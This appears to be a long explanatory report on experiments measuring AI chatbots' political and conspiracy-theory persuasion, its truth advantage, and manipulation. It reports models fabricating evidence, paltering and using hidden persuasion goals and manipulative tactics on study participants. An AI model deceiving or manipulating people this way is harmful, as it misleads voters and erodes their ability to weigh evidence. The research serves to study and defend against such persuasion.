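The falsehoods may not have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose but its persuasiveness did not, though the rise was only 2.5 percentage points, which makes this a weak test. The comparison across all conditions is better evidence. Inaccurate claims didn't predict more persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Models that make as many claims as possible also seem to make more mistakes. Case B is interesting because everything the advocate says is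 true, but a real chatbot that follows his strategy would probably make some false claims, whether or not they made it more persuasive.

The participants were being paid, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people would sit through such demanding political conversations in ordinary life.

### More claims than anyone can check

Suppose a better chatbot made 22 claims in nine minutes and all of them were true. The voter would have less than 25 seconds for each claim, including the time to read the replies and write her own. If checking one properly took five minutes, checking them all would take nearly two hours. Honest argument is supposed to give the listener evidence she can inspect and reject, but in practice she couldn't inspect most of these claims.

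The fact that readers won't check every source can't be enough to make a one-sided case dishonest. A long scientific review may cite hundreds of studies, and no reader will look them all up. Readers can still reasonably rely on it if other experts can check it and its authors would suffer for getting things wrong. A private conversation with a chatbot has neither safeguard unless someone keeps a record of it and is held responsible for its mistakes.

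The voter can also spot-check a few claims, as Finnveden suggests. If 30 per cent are false, checking three gives her about a 66 per cent chance of finding a false one, and checking five about 83 per cent. She can then discount the rest. This works only if the chatbot makes claims specific enough to check and lets her stop to check them. A chatbot that responds to every doubt with five more facts is no longer giving her reasons to weigh. She may come to agree because there seems to be so much evidence, and a campaign can create that impression for a bad rail line too.

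Checking individual claims doesn't reveal what an advocate has left out. Every claim the voter checks in the Case B leaflet will be true, and she may reasonably trust the advocate more as a result, but she still won't know about the five studies he omitted. She would do better to ask him for the strongest evidence against the line. If he answers truthfully, she learns some of what was missing, and if he changes the subject, she has a reason to look for it elsewhere.

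## Whether AI persuasion favours true claims

Voters who can't check most of what a chatbot tells them would still have some protection if false conclusions were harder to argue for than true ones. True claims usually have more evidence behind them, but a speaker willing to invent evidence can always produce more. Researchers have tested whether truth still has an advantage by having the same AI models argue for both true and false conclusions.

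### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 American adults. (Earlier versions, including *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, give different totals.) Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75. A chatbot was then assigned at random to argue for or against the theory, and afterwards the participant rated their confidence again.

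In three of the experiments, the instructions allowed the chatbot to invent evidence, whether it was arguing for or against a theory. A fact-check rated 91 per cent of the theories false and 2 per cent true, so the chatbot was nearly always defending the truth when it argued against one.

| Model | Points towards the theory when arguing for it | Points away from the theory when arguing against it | Share of claims for the theory that were false |
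|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

The first two rows come from the first two experiments, with 1,092 and 814 people. The model did not do detectably better when arguing for the truth in either experiment, and both samples were large enough to make a truth advantage of more than about 4 points hard to reconcile with the results. OpenAI's standard safeguards made little difference, since the ordinary version of GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97 per cent of the conversations where it was told to.

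Arguments for the truth were more likely to change people's beliefs by a large amount, a difference that the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it. The chatbot could persuade many people that there might be some truth in a conspiracy theory, but it was better at getting people to give one up altogether. The pattern was the same with newer models.

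Participants' opinions of the chatbot were a poor guide to its honesty. In the first experiment, compared with people who heard the case against the theory, those who heard the case for it rated the arguments as stronger, learned more that was new to them, and found the chatbot less adversarial. Their trust in AI also rose slightly more. This may be because the chatbot arguing against the theory had to challenge something participants half believed. When Costello and colleagues pooled all four experiments and excluded conversations in which the model hadn't argued as instructed, the chatbots arguing against the theories got better ratings, so the pattern may not hold for newer models.

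### Making the speaker stick to the truth

The third experiment, with 818 people, changed GPT-4o's instructions to require accurate and truthful arguments for whichever side it was on. This cut its effect by roughly two-thirds when it promoted conspiracy theories and made no detectable difference when it argued against them.

Part of the reduction came from the model failing to promote the theory in about 15 per cent of the conversations where it was told to. Often it began presenting accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory, and in these conversations belief in the theory fell by 14 points. But even when the model did argue for the theory, the instruction reduced its effect to 64 per cent of standard GPT-4o's.

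The remaining persuasion seems to be mostly paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theory rose by about 5 points. A ban on false statements therefore helps a good deal, but it still allows paltering.

Comparing this experiment with the others requires some caution because its participants were recruited separately and were about 11 years younger on average than those in the first two experiments. The researchers also didn't preregister the analysis. Still, the age difference wouldn't easily explain why the accuracy instruction affected one direction much more than the other.

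The result suggests that we can't use the likelihood-ratio measure of truth-symmetry to classify a technique without knowing what rules the speaker follows. Making many relevant factual claims favours the truth if the claims have to be accurate, but is close to truth-symmetric if the speaker may make them up. Listeners contributed little to this difference, since they mostly couldn't tell which claims were true.

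In the fourth experiment, 1,272 people each talked to one of four of the most advanced models available at the time. Three of these models appear in the last rows of the table. The models readily promoted conspiracy theories and were effective at it, and arguing for the theories was not consistently more or less persuasive than arguing against them. Gemini 3 Pro made false claims roughly twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 but was no more persuasive, which fits the earlier evidence that the number of claims matters more than whether they are false.

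Unlike the other three models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 usually did not promote a theory when told to. It tried to in only 21 per cent of conversations, refused outright in 16 per cent and argued against the theory in most of the rest. People who talked to it under these instructions believed the theory 14 points less afterwards. Only 3.6 per cent of its claims were false, even though the researchers had allowed it to invent evidence.

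So a developer can build a capable model that is much better at spreading true beliefs than false ones, but other developers evidently hadn't. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, by the research group FAR.AI, found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade people of uncontroversially harmful things, whereas their predecessors sometimes had. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 suggest that a model that refuses to argue for something obviously harmful may still argue for a false conspiracy theory. One cautious model doesn't protect the public from a dishonest campaign, because the people running it can use a different model.

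### Believing something and repeating it

The fourth experiment also asked people to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and say how likely they were to share it. The truth had a large advantage here. Among people who heard the case against a theory, the share who would publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would publish one opposing it rose by 22.

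Arguing for the theories had much less effect on what people would share. After conversations with Claude or Grok, the proportion willing to publish a supporting post rose by about 9 percentage points, but the increase was not quite statistically significant. It didn't clearly change after conversations with Gemini. The gap persisted even among people whose private belief hadn't moved in the chatbot's direction. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful when they might be spreading something false, because being caught would hurt their reputation.

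Nobody published these posts, so the experiment measures intentions. If the finding holds up, it is good news about how far false beliefs spread from person to person. It is less reassuring about the rail line vote, because the ballot is secret and a voter who would be embarrassed to repeat a chatbot's claims in public can still act on them.

### True and false answers to quiz questions

Conspiracy theories are an unusual subject, and other researchers have used questions with known answers. An early example is Google DeepMind's "web of lies" test, in which a model has short conversations about simple questions, such as whether Italy or Mexico had tomatoes first. The model argues for the right answer in half of the conversations and for the wrong answer in the other half.

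*Gemma 2* (Riviere, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) reported results for four Google models tested on 100 people. When arguing for the right answer, the models shifted beliefs towards it by between 18 and 22 per cent. When arguing for the wrong answer, the most persuasive model shifted beliefs towards it by 9 per cent, and the other three had almost no effect. Finnveden based his optimism on results like these when he wrote for Forethought in 2024.

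But human persuaders in the same test moved people by 20 per cent towards right answers and 23 per cent towards wrong ones. The margins of error were wide, around 13 points, but it seems the questions didn't strongly favour the truth. The models may have been bad at lying, or tended to avoid it. If so, it isn't surprising that the advantage shrank as models improved.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) found that models could by then mislead people about as effectively as they could inform them. People took a quiz of ten two-choice questions for money. Some worked alone, and others chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who was paid for persuading them. A random draw determined whether the persuader argued for the right or the wrong answer. People working alone got 70.2 per cent right. Claude raised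 this to 82.4 per cent when it argued for right answers and lowered it to 55.1 per cent when it argued for wrong ones.

Claude lowered people's accuracy by 15.1 percentage points when it misled them and raised it by 12.2 points when it helped them. But accuracy had more room to fall than to rise, because people working alone got only 29.8 per cent of the questions wrong. Claude's help removed about 41 per cent of those errors, while its lies removed about 22 per cent of the correct answers. By this measure, it was nearly twice as good at correcting people as at misleading them, and the human persuaders show a similar ratio. Whether the experiment supports a truth advantage therefore depends on whether we measure total accuracy or how easily each mistaken or correct person changes their mind.

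People may resist false answers better than true ones because some know the right answer. Jones and colleagues provide the best evidence for this. Their participants answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, rated their confidence, and then discussed five of the questions with an adviser that was usually a language model. Across the conversations in which the adviser's record couldn't have affected the comparison, models arguing for a true answer persuaded 81 per cent of the people who disagreed with them, while models arguing for a false one persuaded 71 per cent.

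Nearly all of this advantage came from people who had been confident in their original answer. Among those who were 50 per cent confident, the model succeeded about as often whether or not it was arguing for the truth. Among those who were 90 per cent confident, its success rate was about 17 percentage points higher when it was arguing for the truth. Confident people were hard to shift when they were right but still fairly easy to correct when they were wrong.

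This also helps explain why Costello and colleagues found so little difference. They deliberately chose undecided people, like the voter in the rail example, and Jones and colleagues would expect such people to have the least protection.

Giving reasons may give true claims an advantage. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, some people received only a message stating the adviser's answer, without reasons, and these messages were no more persuasive when they were true. In the full conversations, models persuaded 81 per cent of people who disagreed with a true answer and 48 per cent of those who disagreed with a false one. This comparison is only suggestive, because it was exploratory and each adviser in these conversations was either always right or always wrong. But it fits the idea that having to give reasons exposes some bad positions.

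Part of the difficulty came from GPT-4.5 itself, which sometimes gave up when its assigned answer was too absurd to defend. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would reach half its tenth-day size. The correct answer was day nine, and the model abandoned the false answer, day five, more than half the time, though it almost never abandoned a true one. When the researchers switched to GPT-5 and dropped the questions that caused the most trouble, the model didn't concede once in 702 conversations. GPT-5 was still more successful when it was right, by 78 per cent to 63, but the difference wasn't quite statistically significant. The gap was much clearer for ordinary people playing the adviser, who succeeded 65 per cent of the time when they were right and 33 per cent when they were wrong.

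Human liars therefore did worse in these conversations than in the web of lies test, and AI liars did better. The questions were different and the earlier sample was small, so we shouldn't read much into the reversal. But it seems clear that a more capable model isn't automatically more persuasive when it argues for the truth than when it lies, and any such advantage may depend on lies being hard for the model to sustain.

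### Learning whom to trust

People might still protect themselves by noticing which advisers are usually wrong. Jones and colleagues tested this by having an adviser argue four times for right answers or four times for wrong ones. The adviser then argued for a wrong answer to a question the participant had answered correctly and with great confidence. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, an adviser with a good record persuaded 67 per cent of them, and one with a bad record persuaded 21 per cent. When they didn't learn the answers, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

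The 67 per cent is worrying because the adviser had used an honest record to persuade people of a falsehood. Gorin's patient liar planned to do the same with his two months of sound advice. A good record is useful evidence about an adviser only if the adviser's aims stay the same.

Liu and colleagues found somewhat more encouraging results. Over the ten questions, Claude became less successful when arguing for wrong answers, by about 1.6 points per question, but not detectably less successful when arguing for right ones. People seem to have noticed that Claude was wrong on questions they knew and become more suspicious afterwards. That suspicion might also lead them to reject good advice. After someone had stayed at least 80 per cent confident in a right answer that Claude was arguing against, their overall rate of agreement with Claude dropped from 73 to 61 per cent.

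Neither kind of learning would help the voter much. She will not find out whether the forecasts for the rail line were right until years after the vote, if ever, and she may know too little about railways to notice the chatbot's mistakes.

### When the other side replies

In a real campaign, somebody will usually be arguing for the other side, and the simplest effect is that the two sides cancel out. If one chatbot moves a voter 12 points towards yes and another moves her 12 points towards no, she ends up where she started. That protects her from being misled, but it can also keep her from the truth. If a tobacco company's chatbot is as persuasive as a scientist presenting evidence about smoking, and the two cancel out, the public learns nothing from the scientist.

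Opposition favours the truth only if the opponent does something that works better against false claims than against true ones. Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom example shows how this could happen. Their prosecutor designed an investigation that flagged 30 guilty defendants and 30 innocent ones, a share of guilty defendants just high enough for the judge to convict all 60. If a defence lawyer could then order a further test, under the same duty to report the result, she could choose one that proves a single defendant guilty and reveals nothing about the other 59. Only 29 of those 59 are guilty, or 49 per cent, so the judge would acquit all 59.

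The prosecutor can respond with a test that clears one innocent person. That leaves 58 people, 29 of them guilty, and the judge convicts them all again. As long as there is doubt about anyone, one of the lawyers can gain from another test. The testing stops only when the judge knows exactly who is guilty, and she then convicts only the 30 guilty people. Neither lawyer wanted this outcome, but each had a reason to remove the uncertainty that helped the other.

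This depends on demanding conditions: both lawyers can order any test they like, neither can hide or fake a result, and the judge sees and understands everything. A referendum campaign won't satisfy all of these, and how much of the benefit would remain without them is an open question.

True claims may keep some advantage in a structured debate. In Khan and colleagues (2024), *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, two AI debaters argued for different answers to the same question over several rounds. The design included a version with the order of the answers swapped, to guard against favouring whoever went first. Judgments became more truthful when the debaters were more persuasive. A single persuader, by contrast, can use greater skill equally well for a lie. A plausible explanation is that skill helps the debater with the right answer expose mistakes more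 than it helps the opponent hide them.

In experiments by Costello and colleagues, correction reversed a chatbot's persuasion when it had promoted a conspiracy theory, but not when it had argued against one. After a chatbot had promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that it had probably misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, this reduced belief by 19 points, to almost 6 points below where it had started. In the fourth, people who had heard the case against a theory also talked to the correcting chatbot, and they kept their new doubts.

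The correcting chatbot differed from a real opponent, though. It was told to rebut only false claims, whereas a rival campaign would attack true ones as well. It also had the full transcript of the first conversation, including the first chatbot's instructions, and it spoke to people immediately afterwards. Costello and colleagues suggest that chatbots arguing against conspiracy theories might have an advantage over rivals promoting them, because of the difference in what people are willing to share. That is a reasonable guess, but their participants never heard from two competing persuaders.

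### Where opposition fails

One side may have more money. In the rail line example there are ten studies, five on each side, each with a 60 per cent chance of being right. If the yes campaign can afford to tell the voter about all five of its studies and the no campaign about only two, and she doesn't allow for what she hasn't heard, she would be 77 per cent confident in the line. That is lower than the 88 per cent she would reach if she heard only from the yes campaign, but still well above the 50 per cent that all ten studies together support.

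Another problem is that the two campaigns may talk to different people. If half the voters hear only the five favourable studies and the other half hear only the five unfavourable ones, the first group will be 88 per cent confident that the line is worth building and the second group 88 per cent confident that it isn't. The campaigns will have misled every voter, but their effects will cancel out in the vote count, so someone looking only at the result might conclude that they had made no difference.

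Private conversations make rebuttal harder still. Opponents can find and answer a false claim in a leaflet or a television debate, but they can't answer what a chatbot told one voter because they don't know what it said. It may also have made different claims to her neighbour. Publishing the conversations, or at least letting independent researchers examine a sample, would restore some of the opponents' ability to reply, though it would raise privacy concerns.

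The most serious difficulty arises when the listener can't tell a good rebuttal from a bad one. Suppose the yes chatbot gives the voter an accurate cost estimate, and the no chatbot replies, falsely, that the government withdrew the estimate last year. She knows that one chatbot is wrong, but not which. If a true rebuttal of a false estimate would have impressed her just as much, the exchange has taught her nothing about the cost. More rounds won't help if each new claim is just as hard to check.

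She can do a little better, without checking the claims herself, by noticing where the two sides agree. If the no campaign concedes a point in favour of the line, which it has every reason to dispute, that point is more likely to be true than one that only the yes campaign makes. This doesn't work if neither campaign knows the truth or both have a reason to hide the same fact.

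## Measuring how far people are moved

Most of what researchers know about the persuasiveness of chatbots comes from one kind of experiment. It measures efficacy, which is how far an attempt at persuasion changes beliefs or behaviour compared with a control group. The measured effect depends a good deal on which control group the researchers choose, and the effect may be much smaller in a real campaign.

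### The standard experiment

Suppose researchers want to know how far a chatbot can raise support for the rail line. They would typically do the following:

1. Ask each participant to rate their agreement with building the line, from 0 to 100.
2. Use a computer to assign people at random to a treatment group or a control group.
3. Have the treatment group talk to a chatbot that argues for the line, while the control group does something else, such as chatting about gardening.
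4. Ask everyone for a second rating.
5. Compare the groups' average second ratings, usually adjusting for the first ratings to make the estimate more precise.
6. Ask again weeks or months later, to see how much of the difference remains.

The control group is there because people's answers change for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, shows how misleading a simple before-and-after comparison can be. In its Canadian experiment, a chatbot promoted Mark Carney to people who already supported him. The stated chance of voting rose by 5.4 points among those who had been less than certain to vote and fell by 1.2 points among those who had said 100 per cent.

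Lin and colleagues found no clear effect on the chance of voting when they compared Carney's supporters with others who had talked to a chatbot promoting his rival, Pierre Poilievre. The chatbot's apparent success in encouraging waverers, and its apparent tendency to put off the committed, could both appear without any real effect. People who start at 100 can only go down, and people who give an unusually low answer tend to give a higher one next time even if nothing has happened, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

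The choice of control group also determines what the experiment measures. Suppose support for the rail line starts at 50 in every group and rises to 60 among people who talk to the yes campaign's chatbot.

| Comparison | Rating | Apparent effect | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same people beforehand | 50 | 10 points | Any change, whatever caused it |
| People who chatted about gardening | 51 | 9 points | Talking to the chatbot instead of hearing no argument |
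| People who read the yes leaflet | 56 | 4 points | The chatbot's advantage over a leaflet |
| People who talked to the no campaign's chatbot | 43 | 17 points | The gap between the two campaigns |

All four figures could be correct, but a headline that gave the 17 points without mentioning the rival chatbot would exaggerate what the yes campaign had achieved.

### The persuasion rate

An average shift doesn't show how many people changed sides. A rise of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10, or that one person in five moved by 50, and these could have very different effects on a referendum. Studies of newspapers, advertisements and canvassing are also harder to interpret because the message often misses some of the treatment group and reaches some of the control group.

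The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow proposed a measure that deals with both problems, called the persuasion rate. It estimates what share of the people who received a message, and would otherwise have disagreed with it, changed their minds because of it:

(difference in support ÷ difference in exposure) ÷ share who would not have agreed anyway

Suppose a message about the rail line reaches 50 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of another. Support is 32 per cent in the first group and 30 per cent in the second, and about 30 per cent would have agreed without any message. The extra 40 recipients in every 100 people produced two extra supporters, so the message won over 5 per cent of those who received it. But 30 per cent of the recipients already agreed, leaving 70 per cent who could change. Dividing 5 by 70 gives a persuasion rate of about 7 per cent. (Strictly, slightly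 fewer than 30 per cent would have agreed anyway, because the message also reached some of the second group, but the answer is still about 7 per cent.)

A two-point difference in support can come from a fairly persuasive message that only some people saw. Exposure may be the most important number in a real campaign, but a laboratory experiment doesn't need to adjust for it, because everyone in the treatment group has the conversation and nobody in the control group does.

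### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* is the most thorough comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders. It reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal, chatted by text with an AI model or a human, and rated the proposal again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was an AI or a human. The control group talked to GPT-4o about a non-political topic.

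The researchers ran a tournament for 1,154 ordinary people and invited back about the top tenth. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and could spend about eight paid hours researching them. The 19 professional canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. To encourage effort, the researchers offered the best human persuaders in each group up to £1,000, except for the ordinary people who hadn't come through the tournament.

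| Human persuaders | Their effect compared with the neutral chat (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The same AI conversations moved people about 13 points more than a neutral chat did, but less than 5 points more than a conversation with an elite debater did. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to humans, depending on the group. The 48 per cent isn't a persuasion rate, since some opponents would also have changed their answer after a neutral chat. If 10 per cent had done so, for example, the persuasion rate would be 42 per cent.

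For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had moved people, and check what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more factual claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which could easily be chance.

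Holding the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed worked much better, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The debaters had averaged 54 words per message and taken about a minute and a half to write each one, whereas the AI had written 294 words almost instantly. Under the new limits, the AI also made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, which fits the earlier finding about information density.

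The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from producing more argument in the time available, not from arguing better sentence for sentence. This is a real advantage in text, but it may not carry over to other settings. The humans couldn't paste in prepared material or type while waiting for a reply, though a campaign could allow both. People also speak faster than they type, so a human debater might do better on the telephone. All the persuaders were strangers, so the results don't show that a chatbot would persuade people more than a friend or a family doctor would.

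In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to explain what a donation would achieve, and compared it with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and Claude increased it by 21. Participants gave real money, but giving away part of an unexpected bonus is easier than setting up a monthly payment.

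An earlier review seems to contradict these results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants. It estimated the average difference between AI and human persuaders at 0.02 standard deviations in favour of AI, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The review's search ended in May 2025, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message, so the chatbot couldn't respond to objections or keep adding facts. Results also varied so much between studies that the average is a poor guide to any particular case. The review is good evidence that AI had no general advantage over people in the early studies, but it is weak evidence against experiments with later models in long conversations. It also doesn't show that AI failed to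 persuade, because the difference would be zero if AI and people were equally persuasive.

### Voters in three countries

Elections are a harder test than policy proposals, since many voters have already chosen a side. Before the 2024 presidential election, Lin and colleagues assigned 2,306 Americans to a chatbot that promoted either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. They later ran similar experiments in Canada and Poland.

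*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the American conversations took about six minutes and moved support by around 2 to 3 points out of 100. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that in conversations about policy, the pro-Harris chatbots moved Trump supporters nearly 4 points towards her, and the pro-Trump chatbots moved Harris supporters 2.3 points towards him. David Rand, who worked on the research, told Marketplace (*Candidates campaign for AI attention*, 2026) that the effects were perhaps three to four times those of a standard political advertisement.

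Participants also said how they would vote if the election were held that day. Each participant talked to a chatbot on one side or the other, so the effect can be measured by comparing their answers with those of people who talked to the rival chatbot, or with their own earlier answers.

| Candidate the chatbot promoted | Extra support compared with the rival chatbot (percentage points) | Change after the conversation (percentage points) |
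|---|---|---|
| Harris | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| Trump | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Carney | 8.4 | 5.0 |
| Poilievre | 9.8 | 7.2 |

In Poland, the gap between rival chatbots was 9.5 points for Rafał Trzaskowski and 6.3 for Karol Nawrocki. Myers and Rosenbluth (2025) report in *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* that about one in ten people in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the United States, switched to the chatbot's candidate. This count may include people who would have changed their answer anyway, so the comparison between groups is more informative.

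Vargiu and Nai report larger effects, of more than 10 points, in an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. A likely reason is that people knew less about the measure than about Trump and Harris, and had weaker loyalties to either side.

Facts again seemed to make the chatbots more persuasive, but not in every case. When Lin and colleagues told the pro-Poilievre chatbot to avoid facts and evidence, support for him changed by 2.5 points instead of 7.2. The same instruction made no clear difference to how many people said they would vote for Carney, or for either candidate in Poland.

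Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but those promoting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, despite instructions to stay factual. In Canada, the chatbot promoting Poilievre still gained him at least as much support as the other chatbot gained Carney. About a third of the persuasive effect remained a month later.

### From opinions to actions

A campaign ultimately wants votes, signatures or money, and a change of opinion may not produce them. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 14,779 British adults and eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. After about seven minutes with a chatbot, participants could go to a separate website and sign with their name and email address. The researchers counted only people who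 completed every step.

Compared with a neutral chat, the persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second experiment (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). A moderate relationship is still possible, because there were few conditions and the strategies differed little in how many signatures they produced.

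Supplying information about the issue was the most effective strategy for changing opinions but the least effective for getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a chatbot that could combine all the strategies, including emotional appeals and helping people plan how they would act.

One explanation is that the two effects occur in different people. The conversations mainly changed the opinions of people who didn't already support the cause, and mainly increased signing among people who did. Lin and colleagues found something similar in the United States, where chatbots won over some opposing voters and made supporters of their own side say they were more likely to vote. An experiment that recorded only opinions about the rail line could therefore fail to detect that a chatbot was very good at getting existing supporters to vote.

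### Whether people mean what they say

Most of these results rely on self-report, and participants may say what they think the researchers want to hear. Psychologists call this a demand effect. Random assignment doesn't remove it, because only the treatment group has just heard a chatbot argue for a particular answer. The risk seems greater when people know the purpose of the conversation, as they did in the experiments by Lin and colleagues, according to Nature Asia (2025).

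Signing a petition under your own name is harder to explain as politeness than moving a slider, but participants were still responding to a request in a paid study. Another useful check is whether the effect lasts, since someone who was only being polite has little reason to give the same answer months later. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* followed up with its participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among the 2,782 who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

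The remaining 1.9 points are hard to explain as a demand effect, so at least some of the original change was probably real. The other 11 points could have been politeness, a real change that faded, or both. The effect on donations was no longer detectable for either Claude or the canvassers when participants received another £1 about four and a half months later.

This makes timing important for a campaign. A conversation the night before the referendum might have several times as much effect on the vote as one in the spring. Repeated conversations might also sustain the effect, but someone who has heard the same case five times may have little left to learn from a sixth.

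### Outside the laboratory

The experiments also have an advantage over campaigns because researchers pay people to pay attention. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that changing minds is the "easy" part once someone is listening. Getting their attention is harder, and he thinks shifting a view they already hold is harder still. Vargiu and Nai add that real voters hear many competing messages and can ignore any of them.

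Early figures from campaign texting support Simon's point about attention. Before the 2026 midterm elections, some American campaigns began using AI to hold text conversations with voters. CBS News reports that one congressional campaign in West Virginia sent 23,000 texts and had conversations with about 400 people, or 1.7 per cent. Vector Political, a Democratic firm, said its 3 million texts had led to more than 35,000 conversations.

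If each conversation raised the chance of a vote for the candidate by 2.1 percentage points, as Lin and colleagues found for Harris, the West Virginia campaign would have gained about 8 votes and Vector's clients about 700 between them. With the larger Canadian effects, the campaign would have gained roughly 20 to 30 votes and Vector's clients 1,750 to 2,500. These figures may be too high, because people who choose to reply may already support the candidate, and the effect may fade before polling day. On the other hand, Vector says that 10 to 20 per cent of those who reply keep talking for at least an hour, far longer than in the experiments.

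The cost of reaching people also limits the savings. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with AI costs between $48 and $75, including the cost of reaching them, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving is worthwhile for a campaign but not revolutionary. Most of the remaining expense is presumably finding people willing to read the chatbot's messages, since generating them costs almost nothing.

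The attention problem is smaller when voters start the conversation, because people who ask a chatbot about a ballot measure are already paying attention and probably expect an answer rather than a sales pitch. Marketplace describes a candidate for a transit board near Denver who found that chatbots often had no information about his race. To give them some, he set up profiles for himself and his opponents on Ballotpedia, an election information website. If campaigns can influence the sources chatbots use, response rates to text messages will understate the campaigns' reach.

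The best way to settle the dispute would be to test AI persuasion on real voters, but the low response rate makes this difficult. If AI texts about the rail line went to a random half of the electorate, 1.7 per cent replied, and the conversation persuaded 5 per cent of those people, support in that half would rise by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Detecting such a small difference reliably would take more than 4 million voters in each group.

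It would be more practical for the campaign to wait until people replied, then randomly assign them to a chatbot that discussed the rail line or one that discussed something else. This would measure the effect on people willing to talk, which the campaign could multiply by the response rate to estimate the overall effect. The figures from West Virginia and Vector can't be used to estimate either effect because they count conversations without a comparison group.

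### The same shift by different means

Even a perfect field trial would not show whether the chatbot had informed voters or manipulated them. If the balanced chatbot in Case A and the campaign's chatbot in Case C, with its guilt trip and false deadline, each raised support for the rail line by 10 points, they would get identical scores. A follow-up might not distinguish them either, since a false belief can last as long as a true one.

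As in the conspiracy theory experiments, participants' impressions of honesty are a poor guide to accuracy. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was only 0.05. People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

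Transcripts are more revealing than before-and-after ratings. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, examined conversations from an earlier experiment in which a chatbot argued against conspiracy theories. Some participants dismissed it as naive, and one complained that it interpreted everything "as sunshine and rainbows". Wardle and colleagues argue that people's assumptions about a chatbot affect how they respond to its arguments, and that ratings don't capture this. The same change in rating may occur because someone has weighed the evidence or because she assumes that a computer must know best.

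## Measuring manipulation separately from persuasion

Before-and-after ratings don't distinguish manipulation from honest argument, so some researchers also measure propensity, which is how often a chatbot uses manipulative tactics, whether or not they work. Propensity measures process harm. The largest experiment to measure both propensity and efficacy (how much a model influences people) suggests that propensity doesn't predict efficacy, so developers probably can't estimate a model's influence by reading its transcripts before release.

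### Nine studies of one model

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people. They ran nine studies, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants rated their initial view from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject, and rated it again. About a third of them learned in each of these ways:

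- They turned over information cards that favoured one side.
- They talked to a chatbot that had a hidden goal of winning them over to one side, and instructions not to deceive them or invent information.
- They talked to a chatbot that had a hidden goal and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.

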